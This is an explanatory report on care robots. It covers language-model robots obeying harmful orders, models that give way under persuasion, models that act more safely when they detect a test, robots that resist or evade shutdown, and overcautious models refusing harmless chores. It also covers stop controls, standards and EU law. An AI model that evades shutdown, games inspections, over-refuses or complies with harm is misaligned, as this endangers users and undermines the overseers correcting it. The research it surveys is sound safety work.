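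Another case from Briggs and colleagues is similar to the walking stick example. A contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor meant no harm, but the robot didn't understand property. Briggs and colleagues add that if the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have taken this as implied consent. That seems too generous, because a user who asks for the neighbour's stick shows that she knows whose it is, but not that the neighbour has agreed. The robot could ask her whether the neighbour knows, or ask the neighbour.

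The robot would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. In one of Briggs and Scheutz's tests of the checklist, a person told the Nao to walk forward when it was near the edge of a table. It refused because there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked off the edge into their arms. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into a bad fall. A false "She said I could borrow it" would work on the same robot in the same way. A checklist like this protects people much better against mistakes and casual mischief than against a competent liar.

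### How to say no

A refusal may do some good even if the robot can't be sure the order is wrong, because it may make the person reconsider. Briggs and Scheutz had people order a Nao robot to knock down three towers of drinks cans. As each person came in, the robot finished building the red tower and said how proud it was. With one group it obeyed every order, and everybody had it knock the red tower down. With the other group it protested up to three times when told to knock down the red tower, the last time kneeling and making a sobbing noise, and would obey only a fourth order. Of the 23 people in that group, 12 left the tower standing. Briggs and colleagues report similar effects with a robot that didn't look human and with written protests.

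A person was secretly controlling the robot in these experiments, so they show how people respond to a refusal, not whether a robot can tell when to refuse. The participants also had little reason to want the tower down, and a user who needs a stick to reach the toilet might be harder to dissuade. Sobbing is also a poor method for a care robot, because a robot that can stop its user from borrowing a stick by crying can also pressure her into renewing a subscription. The British principles of robotics rule out using the illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable users.

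Plainer refusals can work too, but the wording matters. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two players the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot answered with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to…?") or with a rebuke that said the request was wrong. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet. Briggs and colleagues conclude that the refusal should match the offence, and that an unsure robot should lean towards the gentler refusal if the aim is to keep people liking it.

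A gentle response can also be risky. In earlier work, Williams and Jackson found that a robot that asked for clarification about an improper order instead of rejecting it could have a bad influence on the speaker and any bystanders. The robot's question should therefore make its objection clear. In the walking stick case, it could ask, "Does your neighbour know you're borrowing it?", because the user may have an innocent explanation. If she says that she wants to see the neighbour struggle, the robot should refuse.

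In 2021 Briggs and colleagues advised against letting language models such as GPT-3 compose a robot's refusals, because these models produce fluent text regardless of whether it is true or moral. Designers have since gone further by using language models to choose a robot's actions.

### Which orders do language models accept?

Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots from December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Llama 2. They told each chatbot to imagine a language model in control of a robot that had arms, received accurate descriptions of its surroundings and could talk to people. The chatbot then filled in a table, marking each task "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and rating its difficulty on a five-step scale from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". Some tasks were ordinary chores, and 31 were harmful, including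 theft, blackmail and spying.

HuggingChat accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only task all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids. Azeem and colleagues point out that many wheelchair users compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs. A robot that puts a woman's walking frame in the corner has confined her to her chair without touching her. A cleaner might innocently ask it to move the frame to clear the floor, and Louis's daughters-in-law took his sticks away because they thought a frame was safer. Azeem and colleagues would have the robot take an aid away only with its user's permission, which is a sensible rule that a designer could write in advance.

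The chatbots were more likely to reject a harmful task when it was named than when it was described. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. In separate tests, an older version of GPT-3.5 rated blind, mute and paralysed people low on trustworthiness, and chose pity as the expression a robot should show to a blind person. A rule about harmful orders wouldn't prevent this bias, because it doesn't come from an order.

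Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task, just as engineers would ground an aircraft after a single critical failure. One run was enough to fail all four models by that standard, but it gives little evidence of how often any of them would fail. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), a press release about the study, refers to prompting robots, but the safety test involved no robot. The written test left out anything a camera might show, such as the owner of the frame reaching for it, and didn't establish whether a model that calls a task acceptable would go on to do it. The models are also three years old, which is a long time for language models.

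Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, studied a setting closer to care. They put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital attendant with 11 skills, in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. They gave each model 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, to give one patient another's medicine, or to block the nurse from reaching a patient. Another language model judged the responses. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4 per cent of cases, with individual rates from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. The median violation rate was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Newer models and larger models generally did better.

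Orders to steal supplies or smash equipment were refused more often than orders to delay an emergency response or adjust a device, which can sound like routine work. Some orders in the harmful set are ambiguous. For example, an order to increase the oxygen from a life support machine might be right if it came from a doctor. Even a robot with good ethics can't judge that order well if it doesn't know who is speaking.

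Nakao and Takemoto also tried reminding the 17 worst models, before and after each order, to be responsible. Violations fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent, and one medical model went from refusing 7 per cent of harmless orders to refusing 96.3 per cent. A robot constitution gives far more guidance than a one-line reminder, but the result suggests that a weak model may not follow good instructions even when it has them.

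### What the models do when they control a robot

A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five dangerous tasks. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real two-armed robot, six models refused 18 per cent of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers. Three of those models refused 41 per cent of 252 trials in which they set the angles of the joints. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

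The models often failed to recognise an object or predict what would happen to it, so the results are more about hidden hazards than malicious orders. But somebody with bad intentions can also give an order that sounds harmless. Ignorance also doesn't fully explain the results, because the models still refused only 18 per cent of the time when Sun and colleagues told them what the objects were. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in text to stab a doll, which would hurt nobody, but then attempted it in every simulated trial with the same list of objects.

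*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 91 hazardous household scenes. When asked, ten of twelve models judged more than 87 per cent of the orders risky, but only two refused more than 70 per cent of the time when they controlled the robot. The models did particularly badly with poisoning hazards, such as medicine within a child's reach, and 61.1 per cent of those episodes ended in a dangerous arrangement. In another scene, GPT-6 Astra judged that closing a microwave door near a cat was risky, but then tried to close it without touching the cat and hit the animal.

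In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in control of a small robot arm. Over 15 trials with harmful orders such as "put the knife in the toy basket", the model refused none. It completed four and failed at the others only through clumsiness. Grover then showed the model the opening camera pictures from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the orders. It declined all 15, while accepting all 15 of a separate set of harmless orders. Grover suggests that this difference arose because the software connecting the model to the arm kept prompting it for the next movement towards the user's goal, without asking whether it should pursue that goal. The software let the model stop early only if the robot couldn't achieve the goal.

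Azeem and colleagues had found something similar in a written test, where the chatbots made fewer mistakes if the table had a column for acceptability. Asking a question before each task takes little effort, and a care robot should probably do it. But Grover tested this on only three orders, whose wording made the danger obvious, and asked the question only at the start, so it wouldn't help if a child walked in halfway through.

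A larger test suggests that the best models can now do better than this. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models 11 laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene made an otherwise harmless order dangerous. Overall, the models carried out 14 per cent of the dangerous tasks in conversation and 47 per cent when controlling a simulated arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2 to 80 per cent. The two GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, stayed at or below 10 per cent throughout, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent.

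Alt's tasks included a knife and a toy box, adapted from Grover, so GPT-6 Astra's much better result is surprising. Alt's robot could speak to the person in charge, and the model could stop at any point. The model also chose ready-made actions such as "pick" and "place" instead of working out joint angles. These differences may explain the result, but neither researcher tested that. An option to refuse is not enough by itself, because the models Chang and colleagues tested also had one.

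Alt also had the person in charge push back after a refusal. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot, it carried out only 2 of 220 dangerous orders straight away, but gave way in another 54 cases. Most of the models that gave way in the test did so after the first, mildest reply, an assurance that it would be fine. The Nao showed much the same weakness at the edge of the table. Alt suggests that an override should count only if the person shows they understand the specific danger. For the pills, this would mean accepting "I know I could have a stroke, and I still don't want it", but not "don't worry about it".

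The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 attempts to persuade them. They were also the least useful, leaving 20 and 28 per cent of the harmless tasks undone when they controlled the arm, although failed movements accounted for some of this. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in written decisions about pictures and videos. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra almost never agreed to pursue a harmful goal, but they were needlessly cautious in 26 to 49 per cent of the safe cases. Such caution wastes time in a laboratory, but a user who can't reach the kettle would go without tea if a care robot refused to make it.

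At the end of 2026, the best proprietary models will usually refuse an order that is plainly meant to hurt someone, at least if the robot's software lets them. The open-weight models that a small manufacturer might prefer for cost or privacy are much less reliable. People have also bypassed the safeguards on robots controlled by language models. None of Alt's tasks involves somebody who is entitled to accept a risk to themselves, though these are the people who matter most in care. A model that has learned to resist all persuasion might be right to refuse an order involving the neighbour's stick but wrong to refuse the user whisky.

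Few of these tests deal with old or disabled people. The review *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) describes safety mechanisms in that field as relatively modest and notes that few studies report systematically how their robots fail. One promising approach requires other software to check the model's output before the robot moves. *VoiceGuard* (2026) does this for a wheelchair-mounted arm, but so far only lab members have tried it, with a fixed tray of objects.

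### Whose side is the robot on?

Even a robot that recognises every harm has to decide how much other people count. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrates this problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a fictional robot owner called Harriet.

In one of Russell's examples, Harriet has forgotten her wedding anniversary and scheduled an important meeting at the same time as the dinner, so her robot delays the plane of the person she is meeting. A robot that serves only Harriet's preferences will avoid such schemes if she cares about other people, but if she doesn't, it has no reason to consider their interests. Laws would forbid some of what it might do, but Russell doubts that prohibitions can restrain a capable machine that has an incentive to get around them.

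The opposite design gives everyone's preferences equal weight. When its owner comes home hungry after a long day, a robot built this way tells her that people in South Sudan need help more urgently and that she will have to make her own dinner. It may well be right about who needs help more, but people wouldn't buy it, and it would be dangerous for a user who can't make her own dinner.

Russell suggests that the robot should have some special loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society could compensate her if it wants the robot to help others as well. Robots could also coordinate so that they don't all leave for the same emergency.

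Who pays for a care robot is a bad guide to whose interests it should put first. Washington's Medicaid programme pays for ElliQ, and the Beijing robot in effect belongs to the daughter who bought it. If payment decided the matter, the robot would put the interests of the insurer or the daughter ahead of those of the person it looks after. A nurse is a better model. She puts her own patients first because they are her patients, whoever pays her, but she doesn't steal blankets from the next ward to keep them warm. Designers could copy this by setting fixed limits on what the robot may do to anyone and letting it favour its user within them. For example, it could queue for the last portion of soup for its user, but not take soup from a neighbour's tray.

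Limits on doing harm don't determine when the robot should help. Suppose the neighbour falls in the hallway while the user is waiting for her tea. A robot loyal only to its user would make the tea. It seems clear that it should help the neighbour first, as any decent visitor would, provided that the user is safe alone for a few minutes. If she isn't, the robot should ring for help and stay with the user. A designer can write that rule because the stakes are so unequal. The choice is harder when two people with similar needs share the robot, as a couple might. Somebody would have to agree with both of them beforehand how it should divide its time.

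Russell also discusses people who want others to suffer. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who would exclude sadistic and malicious preferences when adding up what people want, and cautiously suggests that designers do the same. This gives the right answer if the user wants the neighbour's stick out of spite. A robot can rarely detect spite, but the neighbour's risk of falling is a good enough reason not to take the stick, whatever the user's motive.

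### Can ethics backfire?

A robot that protects other people has to predict what they will do and what would hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that the robot could use the same abilities to cheat or harm them.

They demonstrated this with two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. The "human" had to walk to the correct one of two buttons, but only the other robot had information about which was correct. That robot continually predicted where the human was heading and what would result from each of five actions it could take, then chose the action with the best predicted outcome. In the ethical version, it did nothing if the human was going the right way, and otherwise waved and pointed to the correct button.

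Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that scored the outcomes. One change made the robot competitive, so it went to the correct button itself, ignoring what the human wanted and sometimes blocking the way. Another made it aggressive, so when the human headed for the correct button, the robot pointed to the wrong one. The human, which they had programmed to trust the robot, turned round and lost.

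This was a simple game with a deliberately gullible player, and Vanderelst and Winfield say the result is hardly surprising. They still conclude that it raises serious doubts about whether it is wise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield writes that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks.

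His greatest worry is hacking. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that criminals can also hack robots without ethical rules, but think those robots are much harder to turn into weapons. An ethical robot's behaviour depends on a small number of rules, so an attacker would have less to change.

That argument is weaker for care robots. Nobody has to hack an obedient robot, because anyone whose orders it accepts can tell it to take the stick. The dangerous part of the experiment was the robot's ability to predict and influence the human, and a care robot needs some of that ability to hand over a cup safely or persuade somebody to take a walk. A robot that runs on a general language model has such abilities with or without a constitution, so removing the rules would leave them in place. The experiment is a better argument for limiting a robot's insight into its user to what its job requires, and for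 giving it a motor too weak to do much damage, since no change to the ethical rules can make the motor stronger.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the rules or having the robot confirm them with a secure server, though they don't expect either measure to stop the most determined hackers. If the confirmation failed, the robot would carry on without its ethical rules. This would be a bad default for a care robot, because a broken internet connection would leave both the user and her neighbour unprotected. A few simple limits built into the robot that work without a connection would be safer.

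Vanderelst and Winfield also worry about adjustable settings, because a user or support engineer might change a robot's ethics by mistake or on purpose. They conclude that it would be best to have no such settings. That would rule out Misselhorn's moral avatar, which avoids paternalism by letting each user set her own ranking of values.

A designer can meet both concerns by asking whom each setting protects. The user should be able to change settings that mainly affect her, such as how often the robot mentions her pills and whether it brings whisky. She shouldn't be able to turn off rules that protect others, such as those against hitting people or taking their belongings. A relative shouldn't be able to change settings that protect her, such as who can watch through the camera, without her knowledge. A record of every change, which she or someone she trusts could read, would help expose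 a son who had secretly given himself access. Some settings are harder to classify. Turning off the fall alarm puts the user herself at risk, but it also affects her daughter, who may be the one to find her after a fall.

None of this restrains a dishonest manufacturer, which writes the rules and controls access to them. Vanderelst and Winfield mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the cars' software recognised official emissions tests and ran the engines more cleanly during them. They see no technical remedy and rely on the damage to a company's reputation if people find out, along with standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. But the threat to its reputation deters a company only if it is likely to be caught. King's College London reports that Azeem and colleagues want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine, which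 would at least give outsiders a reason to check the manufacturer's work.

Inspectors would have to look at robots in ordinary use as well as in a test centre, because language models can detect a test even if nobody has designed them to cheat. In Alt's experiments, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they had detected a possible test in 19 per cent of the dangerous tasks they answered in writing, and in 6 per cent of those in which they controlled the robot. The three open-weight models behaved more safely when their reasoning suggested this. A care robot might therefore refuse to take away a woman's walking frame during an inspection but still take it in her home.

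## What should happen when a care robot is stopped?

If a robot starts to carry off a woman's walking frame and its rules don't prevent this, somebody can still press a stop button. That works well while the robot is holding only the frame, but if it is holding the woman, stopping it could make it drop her.

### Why off is not always safe

Some robots need power to keep people safe, but others are harmless without it. A low robot on wheels, for example, stays where it stopped, and the worst it is likely to do is block a doorway.

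A robot that lifts someone out of bed may rely on its motors to hold her up. If the motors lost power while she was 40 centimetres above the mattress, and nothing else supported her, she would land in less than 0.3 seconds at about 10 kilometres an hour. With most real robot arms, friction in the joints would slow the fall. But if she was between the bed and the wheelchair, she would fall further and hit the floor.

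A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when the motors stop. The top of a rigid 1.5-metre pole hits the ground at about 24 kilometres an hour when the pole tips over. A robot's knees would probably buckle first, but a user with poor mobility might not get out of the way in time. A robot worn on the legs could give way while the user was on the stairs.

A robot that only monitors its user won't injure anyone by losing power, but it can't call for help while it's off. Suppose the woman in Beijing turned her robot off at night because its screen kept her awake. If she fell on the way to the toilet, her daughter might not find out until the next day.

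Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, which may or may not involve cutting the power. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for personal care robots, *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014), defines a safe state as a condition in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". By that definition, a fall monitor is in a safe state when it is off, even though its user is less safe, because the definition covers dangers that the robot creates and not falls that it misses.

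### Three ways to stop a machine

People often confuse emergency stops with stop categories, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. An emergency stop is something a person triggers, with a single action, to avert danger. A stop category describes how the machine comes to rest. There are three, which come from the electrical safety standards IEC 60204-1 and NFPA 79:

- Category 0: the machine cuts the power to its motors at once. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop.
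- Category 1: the motors keep their power while they bring the machine to a halt, and then lose it.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to a halt and keep their power afterwards.

An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1, depending on the designer's risk assessment. It must not use category 2, presumably because a machine that still has power can start moving again if its software or a sensor fails.

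A category 0 stop is often not the safest. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a mill that rolls metal sheets under high tension. Cutting the power suddenly would leave the tension in the sheet, which might snap, whereas a category 1 stop can reduce the tension gradually. Control Design recommends category 0 for a fire because everyone has to get out immediately, but a patient hanging from a robot's arms can't get out.

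The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for instance when a sensor detects a person too close to a moving arm. After an emergency stop, the machine must stay still until someone resets it by hand, and the reset itself must not set it moving. After a protective stop, the robot can carry on once the way is clear, so category 2 is often suitable. This matters in a home, where a robot might stop for the cat or the user's feet many times a day. If every stop needed a manual reset, a user who couldn't get out of her chair would soon be left with a stopped robot she couldn't reach.

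Protective stops work only if the sensors and software detect the danger. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, but the driver brakes just in time. A care robot might have no driver, and the only person near enough to stop it might be the one it was about to hit.

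### Stopping halfway through a lift

Suppose a two-armed robot is moving a woman from her bed to her wheelchair. Halfway through the move, the woman's daughter sees that her mother's foot has caught in the bed rail and presses the emergency stop.

In a category 0 stop, the woman may fall if the robot's arms have no brakes. Many robot arms have brakes that a spring closes when the power goes off, and these would hold her in mid-air. But if a brake took a tenth of a second to grip, she could drop about 5 centimetres and then stop with a jerk.

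With a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arms, the brakes close and the power goes off. She doesn't drop, but the robot keeps pulling on her foot for a little longer. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels another 5 centimetres if it slows evenly to a stop over half a second. This kind of stop also needs a working controller, which may be the part that has failed. A designer can add a separate timer that cuts the power if the arms haven't stopped in time.

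With a category 2 stop, the motors hold her still, so her daughter can free the foot and let the robot finish. This works well for pausing a lift but badly for stopping a faulty robot, because the faulty parts still have power.

| Stop category | What happens to the woman | What can go wrong | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | she falls, or hangs from locked arms | no brakes, or slow ones | yes |
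| 1 | she comes gently to rest and hangs from locked arms | the arms travel further, or the controller fails | yes |
| 2 | the motors hold her in the air | the robot moves again, or the battery runs out | no |

None of the three gets her down. She may be too heavy for her daughter to lift, and hanging in the air can become painful or make it hard to breathe. It would be safe to turn everything off only once she was lying on the bed, or sitting in the wheelchair with its brakes on, with none of her weight on the robot and its arms no longer around her.

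The robot therefore needs a way to lower her as well as a way to stop. Electric patient hoists commonly have a red stop button and a separate way to lower the patient if the power fails. A robot could have a hand crank or a release valve for the same purpose.

The robot could also lower her automatically whenever someone pressed the stop, but then it might put her down on the trapped foot or the arm of the wheelchair. A lowering control that works only while someone holds it would be safer, because the daughter could watch and let go to stop it. If the user is alone, she would have to work that control herself. If she can't, the robot needs a reliable way to complete or reverse a lift after a fault, or it shouldn't lift her when she is alone.

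Different parts of the robot may also need different safe states. Brakes can keep the arms from dropping her, but a brake on a gripper that has closed on her wrist would keep her trapped. The gripper should loosen unless it is holding her up. Misselhorn's moral avatar, which turns itself off when it finds a fault that makes it unsafe, would have to make the same distinctions, because turning itself off in the middle of a lift could put her in serious danger.

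### What the standards require

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out the general rules for emergency stops. The stop must work at all times and override all the machine's other functions, so a robot's ethical rules or language model must not be able to keep it moving. The stop must halt dangerous movements "without creating additional hazards". The designer must make sure that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button.

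This last requirement is demanding for a care robot. The designer has to make the button safe to press at every moment of every lift, so the daughter doesn't have to wonder whether pressing it will drop her mother. According to one of ISO's notes, equipment such as brakes or magnetic chucks may need to keep working during an emergency stop. A magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a machine cuts it, and if the chuck lost power, the metal could fly off. A robot's grip on a patient should likewise hold during an emergency stop.

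An emergency stop needn't turn off the fall monitor. The stop categories cover power to the motors and other moving parts, not to the microphone or phone connection. ISO normally expects the button to stop the whole machine, but allows exceptions where stopping everything could create additional hazards. A robot could therefore stop moving and still call an ambulance. Anyone who wanted it to stop listening as well would need a separate control.

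ISO began a routine review of this standard in October 2025. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. That exemption might apply to a talking lamp but not to a robot with arms.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including those that fetch things, support the user's body or carry people. Designers have to consider the hazard of the robot making wrong decisions, as well as the varying physical condition of its users. They should first make the robot safe by design, then add safeguards, and only then rely on instructions, because safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A weak arm is therefore better than a strong arm with a stop button. But in 2014 there were no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions, and ISO left figures for elderly people to a future edition.

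The standard doesn't apply to medical devices, and a robot that lifts patients may well be one. Its manufacturer could still follow the standard's safety principles, as ISO suggests.

In June 2026 ISO still listed the 2014 edition as current, but the entry for ISO's *Robotics* showed a final draft of a new edition awaiting formal approval. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the new edition, covers service robots in general, adds clauses on cybersecurity and has a separate chapter on wearable robots that includes a clause on what happens when they lose power. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting people.

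Robots that have to balance are harder to stop safely. Most robot standards assume that a machine is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key standards were lagging behind the technology. Cutting the power to a balancing robot creates a new hazard, which ISO 13850 forbids. A category 1 stop could let the robot kneel or sit down before the power is cut, but not if its balance controller has failed.

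ISO's *Robotics* draft 25785-1 covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It excludes household robots and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that it began in July 2025 and should take three years. ISO was still consulting on the draft in June 2026. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 does cover instability while a robot is travelling, carrying something or colliding with someone. Even so, a family that buys a two-legged robot in 2026 can't rely on a finished standard written for machines that fall over when turned off.

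### What European law requires

Following an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. European politicians have been asking for legal rules on stopping robots for about a decade.

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. One of its annexes, the "licence for designers", recommends that designers include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives. This doesn't settle what a robot should do if it is stopped while holding a patient. The resolution is not binding. The Parliament can ask the European Commission to propose a law, but the Commission can decline, and the licence has never become law.

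The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), binds manufacturers. It replaces a 2006 directive that already contains similar rules on stopping. IBF Solutions reports that a correction moved the date it starts to apply from 14 to 20 January 2027. Most machines must have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Machines on which it wouldn't reduce the risk are exempt. A power failure must not lead to a dangerous situation or let a lifting machine's load fall freely. A robot that dropped its patient when someone pressed the emergency stop would break these rules. However, the regulation excludes many ordinary household appliances, and the maker of a small robot that fetches things might argue that its product is one.

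The regulation also requires that, where relevant, the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine be able to receive information from it remotely and to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may do these things only while able to see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine is working, and the machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This makes sense for a driverless tractor, but in a bedroom it could require a camera on the user, and somebody watching, whenever the robot was working. The phrase "where relevant" may let manufacturers avoid these rules, but it isn't obvious that a lifting robot should go unsupervised.

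Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to what a patient lift needs. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

In December 2026 this doesn't yet apply to any care robot. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes human oversight among the postponed duties. The new dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Whether and when Article 14 will cover a care robot depends on what kind of product it is:

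- If the robot is a medical device that an independent body has to assess, its AI can count as high-risk, and Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028.
- If the robot recognises emotions from a user's face or voice, that function can count as high-risk in its own right, and Article 14 will apply to it from 2 December 2027.
- If the robot is simply a machine, Article 14 won't apply directly to the AI in its safety systems.
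- A companion device that does nothing on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses will probably fall outside Article 14 altogether.

The AI Act originally treated machines like medical devices. The Omnibus moved machines to a part of the Act where the technical duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. Instead, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

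Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that this leaves a gap. Nobody knows yet how fully the safeguards will carry over. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's technical standards to show that their machines are safe, according to a note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). Ståhl and Romani reply that standards can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the European Parliament's researchers describe the rest as still under development.

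The gap is narrower for stopping than for other matters. The Machinery Regulation's rules on emergency stops and falling loads apply whether or not a robot uses AI. The regulation also has some rules for machines that learn, including a requirement that people always be able to correct them. Until the Commission acts, no duty like Article 14's applies to machines. Article 14 also covers whether a person can understand what the robot is doing well enough to know when to stop it.

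### What a stop control can fix

A stop control is useful when the robot is visibly doing something wrong and somebody can react in time. If a robot arm is moving at 25 centimetres a second and its user takes a second and a half to press the button, the arm will have travelled nearly 40 centimetres. A feeding robot's fork may start closer to the user's face than that. ISO therefore treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

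Some users can't press a button because they have fallen, can't use their hands, or have dementia and don't know what the button is for. Designers can help some of them by putting the control closer. ISO 13850 covers ropes and portable controls as well as buttons, so a robot could have a pull cord like the ones in accessible bathrooms. A spoken "stop" command is a useful extra, but it works only while the software is running.

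Another approach is to have the robot move only while the user squeezes a grip. She can then stop it by letting go, even if she is too weak or frightened to reach for anything. A user having a muscle spasm may clench her hand instead, so the grip should also stop the robot when she squeezes very hard, as similar switches on industrial robots do. None of this helps a user who is unconscious.

Often nobody knows that the robot needs to be stopped. A robot that puts the wrong tablets in the box at night looks as if it is working normally. By the time the user feels ill, turning it off will prevent further mistakes but will not treat her illness. It also will not bring back a video of her in the bath that the robot has already sent to her son.

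When harm builds up slowly, there may never be a clear moment to press the off switch. In Boddington's hospital, the robot gave each patient a drink safely, but some of them lost their continence over the following weeks. At home, a robot that fetches every glass of water may leave its user too weak to fetch one herself, though no single glass harms her. A physiotherapist who checked every few months how well she got out of her chair would be more likely to notice the decline than someone watching the robot, ready to switch it off.

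## Would a robot that serves its user let the user switch it off?

An off switch is useless if the robot keeps people from using it. A care robot that plans ahead may calculate that staying on is part of the best way to do its job, so it might guard the switch even though no sensible designer would tell it to.

### Why a robot might keep itself running

Suppose a robot's goal is to get its user to take every pill this week, and its software picks the plan most likely to achieve that. If she switches the robot off on Wednesday, it can't bring Thursday's pills, so the software may pick a plan that keeps her away from the switch. This can happen even if the robot has no fear of death, because staying on helps with almost any task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's version of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

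A robot could avoid being switched off without disabling its switch. It could wait in the hallway, where a user who can't walk can't reach it, or tell her that the nurse wants it to stay on. In both cases, a switch that cuts the power without going through the software would still work, but she wouldn't press it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that it is easy to make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. This becomes harder when a machine has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the button, blocking it or talking people out of pressing it. A robot that makes its own plans with a language model might have these options, while a device that only reads out reminders at fixed times does not.

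A robot that has a reason to stay on may also have reasons to let people stop it. It can have several goals, and one of them could be respect for people's wishes, as Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. But somebody has to give the robot that goal and make it strong enough to outweigh the robot's reason to stay on. In tests, language models, including one running a robot dog, have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad describes a disagreement among researchers about whether unclear instructions explain this.

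### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose giving the robot a single goal, to do what is best for its user, while leaving it unsure what that is. They study the idea in a game between the robot and the user. The robot is considering an action whose value to the user, U, is positive if the action would be good for her and negative if it would be bad. She knows U but can't fully explain her preferences to the robot, which can only assign probabilities to the possible values of U.

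The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, without giving the user a chance to stop it. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which gives a payoff of zero. The robot's payoff is always the same as the user's.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the user would switch it off | Payoff if the user would let it go ahead |
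|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The main theorem assumes a rational user, one who allows every action that would be good for her and stops every action that would be bad. With such a user, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

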